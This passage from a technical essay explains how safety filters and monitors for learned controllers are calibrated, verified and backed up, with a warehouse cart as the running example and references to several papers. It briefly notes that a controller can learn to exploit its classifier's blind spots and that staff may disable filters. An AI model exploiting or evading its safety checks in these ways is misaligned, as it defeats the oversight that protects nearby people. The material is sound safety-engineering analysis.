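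Raising the margin everywhere is wasteful if the errors come from one identifiable source. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studied a simulated car approaching a person who might be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, with nine possible destinations. The car kept updating its estimate of which the person was, and its filter guarded only against movements that were still plausible. In 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause accidents, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that guarded against every possible movement, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%.

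Hu then tested the first filter in 20,000 simulated runs that started from states the filter rated as safe. The car had an accident or left the road in 438 of them, which supports a guarantee of 97.34% safe runs. Of these failures, 338 came from the 475 runs in which the car's guess about the person was wrong. So Hu trained another classifier to predict in which situations the guess would be wrong, and let the filter take control only outside those situations. This left 107 failures in 20,000 new runs and raised the guarantee to 99.21%, but it also meant rejecting about 5% of starting situations. Reaching the same level of safety by raising the margin everywhere would have meant rejecting far more.

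In situations the filter rejects, the car needs a fallback, such as a human driver or a more cautious filter. The guarantee also assumes that the filter's actions do not change how encounters unfold. This assumption is doubtful near people, since a pedestrian may well step out because the car has slowed.

### New dangers unlike the old ones

Every conformal guarantee assumes that new dangers resemble the calibration cases. More precisely, it assumes that the old cases and the new one are "exchangeable", meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A controller can break this assumption by learning behavior that leads to more of the cases its classifier misses. Suppose the nine dangerous calibration cases that score above the threshold all show an arm behind film. If the controller then learns a shortcut past the film-wrapped pallets, and such arms go from 1% of the dangerous cases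 to 10%, the miss rate rises to about 10%, even though the rate estimated from the calibration cases is still 1%.

The simplest repair is to recalibrate after every change to the controller, using dangerous cases that the new controller encounters. Luo and colleagues consider this practical because most of their experiments needed only about 50 such cases. It is much less practical when calibration needs 9,999. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead calculates the most that an update to the controller could shift the cases, and makes the calibration strict enough that the guarantee still holds after the update.

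A filter can also recalibrate itself while the machine is running. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, start from a learned filter that predicts a safety value for each action. After the action, the filter calculates the value again from the new camera image. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin, that counts as an error. The filter sets its margin from its past errors and a number α_t, and a lower α_t means a larger margin. After each step it updates this number:

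α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and λ controls how fast the filter adapts. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, as in the paper's first experiment, each error lowers α_t by 0.04 and each step without one raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error, so the error rate settles at 20% even if the environment changes.

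This guarantee concerns a long-run average. If α_t starts at 0.2, the error rate is certain to be within 1.7 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, but after ten steps the guarantee allows any error rate. If a cart crushes somebody on step three, the correction on step four comes too late. The filter also checks its predictions against its own later estimates rather than the truth, so if it mistakes an arm for film in both images, it records no error.

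In a simulation with a simple car, the adaptive filter did better than a fixed threshold. When random disturbances affected the steering, the car spent an average of 1.7 steps per run in states that the filter rated as unsafe, compared with 4.8 for the fixed threshold and 19.9 without a filter. It reached all its goals in every case. A harder task, with movable obstacles and only camera images to go by, had a much less comfortable result:

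| Filter in the harder task | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, target error rate 40% | 44 | 1.3 |
| Adaptive, target error rate 10% | 20 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter was clearly safer than the fixed threshold for a similar amount of work. But with either filter, the car reached less than a quarter of the goals it reached without one.

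### The cost of caution

In the warehouse, the number of false alarms a stricter threshold adds depends on how much the scores of safe and dangerous cases overlap. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the carts' present rates of 1% misses and 0.1% false alarms. The engineers can then calculate the false alarm rate at any stricter threshold. The last column assumes that every miss causes a catastrophe and that a catastrophe is as bad as a million false alarms.

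| Miss rate | False alarm rate | Needless stops per day | Yearly cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 27 | 1,010,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 270 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5% | 1,230 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.5% | 3,420 | 1,250,000 |

The current threshold is too lax by this measure, and the best one gives a miss rate near 1 in 1,000. The risk budget requires a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, which makes sense only if a catastrophe is as bad as about 24 million needless stops. An operator may well accept that comparison but should know that the budget implies it. Real scores seldom follow bell curves this far from the average, and a blind spot can keep the miss rate high however strict the threshold is, so the engineers should replace these figures with measured ones.

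The table also gives every false alarm the same weight, but the thousandth stop of the day probably does more harm than the tenth, because carts queue behind one another and staff lose patience. Designers may then be tempted to delay braking, as Uber did with its one-second wait.

Staff may go further and switch the filter off. If it is off for a share s of the time, the real miss rate is

s + (1 − s) × m

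If m is 1 in 10,000 but the filter is off 1% of the time, the real miss rate is about 1%. The stricter threshold then achieves nothing, and the carts still make all the extra stops. The engineers should therefore log every time someone disables the filter and include those hours in the miss rate.

Caution does not have to cost performance if the filter is precise and the controller learns to work with it. The proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compares a controller trained behind a filter with the best controller that never causes a failure. Their long-run performance is the same under these conditions:

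- The filter is perfect. It blocks an action only if the action could take the machine out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely, and it blocks every such action.
- Every training run starts inside that set.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The learning method is one that would find the best behaviour in an ordinary environment of this kind.
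- The machine keeps using the same filter after training.

To the controller, the filter is part of the environment, and in that environment every action has a safe result. A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so the best safe behaviour remains available, and the filter rules out any unsafe behaviour that would do better. The proof does not cover how long the learning takes.

The experiments used a simulated car with two tasks. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. Training with this filter produced no violations. A learned filter that evaluated actions by their predicted safety value allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two unfiltered training methods. With either filter, final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered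 methods.

The lost goals in the harder task of Huriot and colleagues do not contradict this proof, because their controller had learned its task without a filter and their filter was far from perfect. The proof does not strictly apply to the carts either, because their filter brakes at 3.3 m when 2.8 m would be enough, so it blocks some safe actions. A controller trained with that filter can at best learn the most efficient way to drive with the extra half metre. If the engineers measure the camera and brake errors more precisely, they can shrink the margin and recover some of the lost efficiency without accepting more risk.

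## Proving that a learned safety boundary holds

A proof can show that a learned safety boundary is correct in every state of a region, not just the states that were tested, and therefore that the miss rate there is zero. But the proof relies on equations that model how each action changes the machine's state, and it no longer applies if the real machine behaves differently.

### Control barrier functions

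Most of these proofs concern a control barrier function, h, which gives every state a number and meets two conditions:

- h is negative in every failure state.
- Wherever h is zero or more, at least one action that the machine can carry out keeps h from falling below zero.

A machine that starts with h ≥ 0 and always picks such an action can never fail, because it would have to enter a state with negative h before failing.

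Researchers usually write the second condition as a limit on how fast h falls. If x is the state, u an action and ḣ(x, u) the rate at which h changes, then wherever h(x) ≥ 0

max over u of ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α × h(x)

Engineers choose the positive number α. Inside the boundary, h may fall no faster than α times its value. On the boundary h is zero, so some action must stop it from falling. A safety filter allows only actions that satisfy this limit.

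For the cart, h is the gap minus the stopping distance:

h = d − (0.2v + v²/8)

If the cart touches something while moving, d is zero and v is positive, so h is negative and the first condition holds. The second condition must account for the 0.2-second delay, because the cart travels the 0.2v metres while it waits for the brakes. Let τ be the remaining delay, which is 0.2 seconds until the brake command goes out and then counts down to zero. Then h becomes d − (τv + v²/8).

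1. During the delay, the gap shrinks by v metres per second. The term τv shrinks at the same rate, so h stays constant.
2. Once the brakes bite, the speed falls by 4 m/s every second, and v²/8 shrinks by v metres per second. This again matches the shrinking gap, so h stays constant.

Braking therefore satisfies the second condition at every speed. A cart that starts braking at 4 m/s with a gap of 3.3 m has h = 0.5 m and stops half a metre from the obstacle.

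If the cart drives at 4 m/s, h falls by 4 m every second. With α = 10 per second, the filter lets the cart hold that speed until h reaches 0.4 m. With α = 1 per second, the cart must start slowing when h reaches 4 m. A filter that checks ten times a second has to brake before h drops below 0.4 m, because h could fall by that much before the next check.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, warns that researchers often propose a formula for h without checking the second condition, and calls such a formula a "candidate". For the cart, the gap d alone is a candidate. With 1 m left at 4 m/s, d is positive, but the cart cannot brake in time to avoid the collision. For a machine with momentum, a valid h has to include the speed.

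### A flaw that sampling misses

The cart's engineers can write down the formula for h, so they do not need a learned one. For a machine whose motion is harder to describe, such as a cart with a swinging load, they might train a network to approximate h.

Suppose such a network is right about the ordinary cart almost everywhere, but for speeds between 3.90 and 3.91 m/s it places the boundary 0.1 m too close to the obstacle. A cart at 3.905 m/s should brake 2.69 m from the obstacle. The network rates it as safe until 2.59 m, so the cart brakes late and hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s.

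The network violates the second condition in this strip. A collision is already unavoidable there, and the learned h is negative in every collision, so whatever the cart does, h must fall below zero by the time it collides.

The strip covers one state in 40,000 if speeds range up to 4 m/s and gaps up to 10 m. Engineers who test 10,000 random states have a 78% chance of missing it. But a cart whose speed limiter holds it at 3.905 m/s would enter the strip on every approach.

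### Exact solvers

To find a state that breaks one of the conditions, an exact solver treats the network as a set of equations, adds the requirement that that condition fails, and looks for a solution. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds everywhere in the region.

The search is hard because each unit in the network can double the number of cases to check. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. A mixed-integer solver gives each unit a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on, so a network with 64 units has up to 2^64 combinations, about 18 billion billion. Solvers rule out most combinations in large groups, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

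### Bound propagation by hand

Bound propagation avoids the exact equations by taking a range of inputs, calculating limits on what each layer of the network can output, and passing these limits to the next layer.

Suppose a tiny network estimates the cart's stopping distance as

0.1 + 0.45v + 0.5 × ReLU(v − 2)

The engineers want to prove that this is never shorter than the true distance, 0.2v + v²/8, at any speed from 0 to 4 m/s. That would be enough to make the network safe to use, because they have already shown that the true formula gives a valid h. Take the speeds from 3 to 3.1 m/s:

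1. v − 2 is at least 1, so the ReLU unit outputs at least 1.
2. The estimate is at least 0.1 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.95 m.
3. The true distance is at most 0.2 × 3.1 + 3.1²/8 ≈ 1.82 m.

The estimate is therefore long enough at every speed in this range, including speeds nobody tested. For the wider range from 3 to 4 m/s, the same steps give an estimate of at least 1.95 m and a true distance of at most 2.8 m, which does not prove that the estimate is long enough. The network has made no error, but the intervals are too loose because the calculation compares the estimate at 3 m/s with the true distance at 4 m/s. If the engineers split the full range into 40 pieces of 0.1 m/s, every piece passes.

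Linear bounds are tighter because they vary with the speed. The curve of the true distance bends upwards, so between any two speeds it lies below the straight line joining its values at those speeds. From 2 to 4 m/s that line is 0.95v − 1, and the network's estimate is 0.95v − 0.9. From 0 to 2 m/s the line is 0.45v, and the estimate is 0.45v + 0.1. The estimate is 0.1 m above the line in both ranges, so two pieces are now enough instead of 40. A single piece from 0 to 4 m/s still fails, because the ReLU unit switches on in the middle and the method has to replace it with a straight line.

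### Prove, refute or split

A verifier repeats these calculations automatically. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use this procedure:

1. Divide the region into pieces and calculate linear bounds for both barrier conditions on each piece.
2. If the bounds show that the conditions hold throughout a piece, mark it as proven.
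3. If they show that a condition fails, stop and return that piece as a counterexample.
4. If they show neither, split the piece along its longest edge and repeat.

Since the second condition involves the rate at which h changes, checking it also required bounds on the network's slopes, which ordinary bound propagation does not provide. Most of the splitting happens where h or the value in the second condition is close to zero. No amount of splitting could produce a proof in the flawed strip from 3.90 to 3.91 m/s, but once the pieces were small enough to fit inside the strip, the bounds could show that the network was wrong.

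A verifier can also run out of time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely applicable tool that returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It first searches for a counterexample by following the network's slopes towards a violation, which takes little compute. It then tries to bound the network's output over the whole region at once. If that fails, it splits the region and processes tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. An "unknown" piece may be safe, but a safety filter should treat it as dangerous.

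### Retraining on counterexamples

When a verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can add it to the training data, retrain the network and run the verifier again, until it finds no more. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes this interaction between an imprecise learner and a formal verifier as working on a surprising variety of problems. The process resembles Christiano's hardening procedure, whose first step was to run the machine in every possible environment. A verifier can carry out that step for a small system because it checks whole regions instead of single cases.

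The loop can also produce a useless network. Each counterexample teaches the network to label more states dangerous, and a network that labels every state dangerous meets both conditions because no state with h ≥ 0 remains to violate them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, where the filters rate a state and an action together. On four simulated tasks, including a robot arm, an ordinary network had no safe set left when it passed verification. A network that processed the state and the action in separate branches and then multiplied the results kept verified safe sets of 0.47 to 0.69, apparently as a share of all combinations of state and action.

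In the simplest task, the network had labelled part of the forbidden zone as safe, and the verification loop corrected this. The filter runs without equations of motion, but the proof uses them.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the loop by building bound propagation into the training. Its method passes whole sets of states through the network and penalises the worst value that each set could produce. A total penalty of zero proves that the network is a valid barrier certificate. On a system with eight variables, FOSSIL, an established tool that uses the loop, needed 17 rounds and 48 seconds on average and succeeded in eight of ten attempts. The new method took one second and succeeded every time.

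### The size of the systems

Vertovec and colleagues compared linear bounds with dReal, an exact solver, on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. Each row is a different system.

| Units in each layer | Pieces checked | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | ran out of time |
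| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | ran out of time |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no comparison |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no comparison |

Linear bounds were more than 300 times faster wherever both methods finished. The last row is probably the cart-pole, a four-variable system in which a cart balances a pole. It needed three million pieces and 36 minutes, although its network was no larger than the one in the first row.

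Li, Hu and colleagues used an exact solver on networks with layers of 32 units, for systems with three to six state and action variables in total, but do not report how long it took. Kranzlmüller and colleagues verified 13 systems with two to nine variables in average times of 0.5 to 19 seconds, but their networks had only about ten units. Their systems had no control inputs, so the proofs cover machines whose behaviour is already fixed. The slowest system had two variables and an exponential term, while the nine-variable system took 1.1 seconds, so the number of variables was not the main difficulty.

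Random noise makes it harder to prove that a learned safety boundary holds. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports certificates that hold over the whole region for noisy systems, but only for systems with up to five variables.

### Proofs with a learned model of the machine

If engineers do not know the equations of motion, they can learn them from data, but the resulting proof only limits the probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) takes this approach using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction with an uncertainty that grows where data is scarce.

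For each proposed action, the filter predicts what would happen if the machine took that action once and then handed over to a simple backup controller. It computes an ellipsoid around each predicted state, large enough to contain the real state with a chosen probability. The filter allows the action only if every ellipsoid stays within the safety limits and the last one lies inside a set of states where the backup controller can keep the machine indefinitely.

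The risks of the individual steps add up. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps is only 90%. The carts make 10 million decisions a year, so keeping the yearly risk to 1% would require a tolerance of 1 in a billion per decision.

The filter did much better than its guarantee, with no violations at the end of training in any of ten simulated tasks. Violations did occur early in training because the learned model was still poor. In the largest task, a hopping robot with 11 variables, the filter overrode the controller at every step, so the robot stayed upright but did nothing the controller had learned. Each check on the cart-pole took between 0.7 and 6.5 seconds, depending on how far ahead the filter looked. A warehouse cart moving at 4 m/s would travel at least 2.8 m, its whole stopping distance, during one check.

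The guarantee also assumes that the predictions closely follow normal distributions. In one navigation task, they failed a standard normality test at 13 of 21 steps.

### What a proof leaves out

The cart engineers can allow for errors in the model by proving the boundary for a range of delays and braking strengths instead of a single value of each. If the delay is at most 0.25 seconds and the brakes achieve at least 3 m/s², a gap of 3.67 m is always enough to stop from 4 m/s. But if an oily floor reduces the braking to 2.5 m/s², the cart needs 4.2 m to stop, so with a gap of only 3.67 m it can hit the obstacle at about 1.6 m/s.

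Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves that if the model's error is unrestricted outside the recorded data, a method that never certifies an unsafe plan must either refuse to answer or give limits too wide to be useful. The same problem arises with the two warehouses in Leeds and Lyon, because we cannot tell from their records how they differ.

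Engineers can estimate a model's error by comparing the model with something more realistic. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025), a controller designed on a mathematical model broke its limits in a physics simulator, but one designed to account for the measured difference between the model and the simulator stayed within them. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the idea to simulators with random noise, where the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Both papers compare a model with a simulator, so they don't measure the difference between the simulator and the real machine.

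Even if the braking model is correct, a perception error can make the safety guarantee fail, because the proof is about the true gap and the filter uses a gap estimated from camera images. A margin can cover small errors in that estimate. But if the perception system misclassifies an arm as plastic film and treats the lane as empty, h is large and positive, and the cart keeps moving.

The proof also covers only the dangers that someone specified. The cart's h accounts only for the gap in front, so the filter would brake hard to keep h above zero even if that could topple a tall load onto a person beside the lane.

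Finally, the proof may not hold if the surroundings break its assumptions. The formula for h assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a person walks towards the cart at 1.5 m/s, they cover 1.8 m in the 1.2 seconds the cart takes to stop from 4 m/s, so the cart needs a gap of 4.6 m instead of 2.8 m. Kim notes that with moving obstacles, safety always depends on an assumption about how fast they can move.

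### How much of the risk a proof can remove

When the model is right, a proof provides evidence that testing can hardly match. A proof of the braking boundary doesn't need the 30,000 dangerous cases that a test would. It also rules out misses however hard the controller searches, even if a planner compares 10,000 actions. The tools are also improving quickly, as the comparison with dReal shows.

Proofs are hard to rely on in open environments because most dangers there have no equations to describe them. The largest systems in these experiments have about ten variables, while a small camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. Faster computers would help with the size, but a verifier would still need a precise definition of which images contain a person's arm. Engineers use a learned classifier because nobody can write that definition. A coding agent is even harder to verify because its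 state includes every file and service it can reach.

For the carts, each argument is right about a different kind of error. If a fifth of the misses come from a wrong braking boundary and the rest from misread images, a perfect proof of the boundary lowers the miss rate from 1% to 0.8%, and the chance of at least one miss in a year from 63% to 55%. The proof is worth having, especially if it takes little effort, but most of the risk remains.

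The proof is more useful if engineers also measure how often its assumptions fail. Given the proof, a cart that starts in a safe state can hit something only if an assumption is false, and some assumptions are much easier to test than the miss rate. For example, each of the fleet's roughly 10,000 false alarms a year also tests the brakes. If the brakes achieve at least 3 m/s² every time, the rule of three puts the share of weaker stops below 0.03% with 95% confidence, provided that false alarms happen in the same conditions as real ones.

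### Assumptions to demand in writing

An assessor should ask for every assumption as a number or a list that somebody can check in use. For the carts, it might look like this:

| Subject | Written assumption | Check in use |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Speeds up to 4 m/s, loads up to 300 kg, level floor | Log every trip outside these limits |
| Brakes | At least 3 m/s² after at most 0.25 seconds | Measure both at every hard stop |
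| Perception | No missed obstacles; gap overestimated by at most 0.2 m | Compare the camera with the laser scanner on the bumper |
| Obstacles | Approach at no more than 1.5 m/s | Measure walking speeds with ceiling cameras |
| Dangers | A complete list of the failure states in the proof | Compare every injury and near miss with the list |
| Software | Exact versions of the network and filter, and the time between checks | Block the cart from starting if anything differs |

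Kim recommends asking whether the proof assumes continuous control or periodic checks, and whether it uses the machine's real limits on braking and steering. Kim also warns about demonstrations that model robots as able to stop instantly. Such a robot can avoid a fixed obstacle by not moving, so its success is no evidence that the same method would keep a cart with momentum safe.

The assessor should also ask how large the verified safe set is and what share of the region the verifier left as "unknown". A proof may be correct but cover a safe set so small that the carts would hardly move.

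When a check fails, the carts should slow down or stop until engineers correct the assumption and repeat the proof. But a check during operation may come too late, because the first weak stop could happen in front of a person. It is better to test the brakes in an empty lane at the start of each shift, and again after someone washes the floor.

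## Limiting the damage when the classifier is wrong

Testing, tuning and proving won't eliminate every miss, so an operator also has to limit the damage misses cause. The risk of a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − (1 − mq)^K, where m is the miss rate, q is the chance that a miss ends in catastrophe, and K is the number of dangerous situations the machine gets into that year. Engineers can lower this risk by reducing q and K as well as m.

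### Asking a mentor

A machine that learns purely by trial and error can find out that an action is fatal only by taking it. If it can ask someone who already knows, it doesn't have to try. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analysed this arrangement mathematically. At each step, a program observes its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action they would take. If μ_t is the chance that step t passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far, the chance of getting through T steps is

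μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The program's regret is the mentor's value of this product minus the program's own value. The goal is for regret to shrink towards zero as T grows, while the program queries the mentor on a shrinking share of its steps. Learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per step shrink, and a program can meet that standard while its total number of catastrophes keeps growing.

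The program can reuse an answer only if similar situations call for similar actions. The model's "local generalization" assumption is therefore that copying the mentor's action from one situation to another adds risk of at most L times the distance between them. If L is 0.01 per metre, using advice for a 5 m gap at a 4.9 m gap adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

Even with this assumption, a program that asks rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although its mentor never would. The proof divides the range of situations into many sections and picks the right action in each one at random, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help in any other. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions, L = 1 and situations on a scale from 0 to 1, the program has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong step has an average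 risk of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, but the program takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The outlook is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a program could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. For that case, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the following method:

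1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The program finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that situation is further away than a set distance, the program asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise it carries out the proposal. It also asks at random now and then, so that the algorithm keeps learning.

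They proved that such a program can approach its mentor's performance, including how well it does its job, in a world where it can't undo some mistakes and nobody resets it. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the number of questions grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The same expression limits the total reward the program loses compared with the mentor. For the carts' 10 million decisions a year, with all the constants set to 1, the limit on questions works out as follows:

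| Dimensions | Limit on the share of decisions that need a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 92% |

To halve this share, the fleet needs 16 times as many decisions with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. These are upper limits, so a real program might ask less often, but the theorem provides little assurance for machines that work from camera images.

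The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because regret measures the program's performance against the mentor's. A program that learns from a careless mentor may be just as careless. A cart moving at 4 m/s also can't wait for the mentor's answer, so it would have to stop before asking.

### Holding back without a mentor

An operator may not have a mentor for every machine. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies how well a program can do if its only safe option is to do nothing. In the paper's model, abstaining always earns zero. Acting means following a previously trained policy, which can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. The program learns the reward for acting only if it acts.

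They proved that a program that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very strange situations are common enough. They also proved that no program can be sure of doing well if every situation is far from the familiar one. Suppose the program faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. In one possible world, acting always earns 1, so a program that never acts gives up 1,000. In another, a single attempt loses 999. The program cannot tell which world it is in until it acts.

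Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius of ln T. It divides this region into small cubes, tries the policy in each cube it encounters, and stops for good in any cube where the results show that acting does harm. Up to a constant factor, the expected regret (here the reward lost compared with always making the better choice) is at most

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(outside)

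where P(outside) is the chance that a situation lies outside the trusted region. This worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, because the program has to learn about each cube separately. For 10 million decisions, the region contains about 7,000 cubes in one dimension, 2.6 million in two and 280 million in three. Even in one dimension, with the constants set to 1, the first term comes to 12 million. The program could lose no more than 10 million by never acting at all, so at this scale the guarantee is empty.

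The algorithm also learns from its mistakes inside the trusted region, so the operator must be able to tolerate the damage they cause. For the carts, the region might be lanes closed to people, where a wrong decision can dent a box but not injure anyone.

### Dangers that look familiar

All of these methods depend on detecting unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm in effect requires a perfect detector of such situations, which nobody has built, and say it is not ready for practical use.

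A detector can fail because it measures similarity by the wrong features. Plaut and colleagues use the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a detector that compared only widths would wrongly treat the spots as alike. The carts have the same problem with an arm behind plastic film. Because the camera has recorded thousands of images of film, the detector treats the scene as familiar, and the cart doesn't stop or ask for help.

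Suppose 60% of the classifier's misses happen in scenes unlike its training data, and a detector flags 90% of those misses. The detector then catches 54% of all misses. The effective miss rate falls from 1% to 0.46%, and the chance of at least one miss in a year falls from 63% to 37%. The improvement is useful, but 37% is still far above the operator's limit of 1%. Engineers should test the detector on the classifier's actual misses, because a test on obviously strange images would make it look better than it is.

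### A simpler controller that takes over

Runtime assurance, also called the Simplex design, pairs an untrusted controller, such as a learned planner, with a trusted one. The trusted controller may be slow or clumsy, but it is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly or prove safe. A switching rule determines which one controls the system at each step.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can be too late to switch to the trusted controller when a short simulation of the untrusted one predicts a failure. Suppose the carts' simulation runs half a second ahead. At 4 m/s, it detects a coming collision only when the cart is 2 m from the obstacle, but the cart needs 2.8 m to stop. Even if the trusted controller brakes perfectly, the cart hits the obstacle at about 2.5 m/s. A longer simulation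 would help this cart, but no fixed length is enough for every machine, because a failure can become unavoidable arbitrarily long before it happens.

The rule should instead check whether the trusted controller could still recover. Miller and colleagues define a recoverable set as a group of states with two properties:

- None of the states is a failure.
- From any of them, the trusted controller's next action leads to another state in the set.

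The untrusted controller may act only if its action also leads to a state in the set. Under this rule, a machine that starts inside the set never fails, as with a barrier function. For the carts, the boundary is again the stopping distance.

This rule reduces performance somewhat. A car's planner might be able to swerve round a stopped lorry at a distance where the trusted controller, which can only brake, would hit it. The rule never lets the car get that close, even if the planner would always have swerved in time.

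To recover some of this performance, Miller and colleagues trained a neural network to do the switching. They rewarded it for each step in which the untrusted controller was in charge and penalized it for a failure. They set the penalty so high that no run with a failure could end with a positive total. With a reward of 1 per step, runs of 400 steps and a discount of 0.5% per step, the penalty comes to about 1,500. In simulations of cars and aircraft following a leader, the network caused no failures and often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than switching rules that looked ahead, which sometimes did cause failures.

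The mathematical guarantee covers only the best possible switching policy, which training doesn't always find. In two of the scenarios, an older rule gave the untrusted controller more time. The comparison also used only three sets of starting conditions per scenario, so it can't rule out rare failures.

The trusted controller must also suit the situation, unlike Cruise's pullover. And if the switching rule measures the gap with the same camera the planner uses, both will miss an arm that looks like film. The switching rule and the trusted controller therefore need a separate source of information, such as a laser scanner.

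### A second check and the misses it shares

If the camera classifier and a scanner each miss 1% of dangers, and their misses are independent, both will miss one danger in 10,000. With 100 dangers a year, the yearly chance of an undetected danger is 1%, which is the operator's limit.

But some misses have a common cause. If two checks each miss 1% of dangerous cases, and the second also misses a tenth of the cases the first misses, they will both miss the same 1 in 1,000 dangerous cases. In general, the joint miss rate is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the second check also misses.

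| Overlap | Joint miss rate | Chance of at least one joint miss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 39% |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 63% |

Two checks can miss many of the same dangers even if they share no parts, because some dangers are hard for any sensor to detect. Suppose 1% of dangers are hard, and each check misses 90% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Each check then misses about 1% of all dangers. Even if their errors on any particular danger are independent, both checks miss 81% of the hard dangers, and therefore about 1 in 120 of all dangers.

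Engineers can reduce the overlap by using checks whose errors have different causes. Two networks trained on the same images and labels will share the labellers' mistakes. A scanner avoids those mistakes, but thick film may block its beam too. A pressure switch on the bumper works whatever the obstacle looks like, but only on contact. People who approve a coding agent's commands are also a second check, and engineers have to measure how often these reviewers catch dangerous commands.

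### Estimating the overlap

To estimate the overlap, engineers run both checks on the same dangerous cases and count the results. They might stage 10,000 dangers with dummies:

| | Scanner catches it | Scanner misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera catches it** | 9,810 | 90 |
| **Camera misses it** | 90 | 10 |

Each check missed 100 dangers. If their misses were independent, about one danger would have got past both, but ten did. Each check therefore missed an estimated 10% of the dangers the other missed, and the estimated joint miss rate is 1 in 1,000. The 95% upper limit for a count of ten is about 17, so the true joint rate could be as high as 1 in 590.

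Both checks have to run on every case, even after one has raised the alarm. If the cart brakes as soon as the camera detects a danger, the scanner may never get close enough to be tested on it, and nobody learns whether the scanner would have detected it. Staged dangers are a much better test than logs from normal operation, because a danger that both checks miss usually leaves no record if it causes no harm.

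Engineers can also estimate the joint miss rate by running the scanner only on dangers that the camera missed. If the camera misses 1% of dangers and the scanner catches all 300 in the test, the rule of three puts the overlap below 1% and the joint rate below 1 in 10,000. But collecting 300 camera misses takes about 30,000 dangers, as many as a direct test requires. Engineers can find misses faster by searching for them, but those misses may not be typical, so the overlap measured on them may not be either.

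### One deletion at PocketOS

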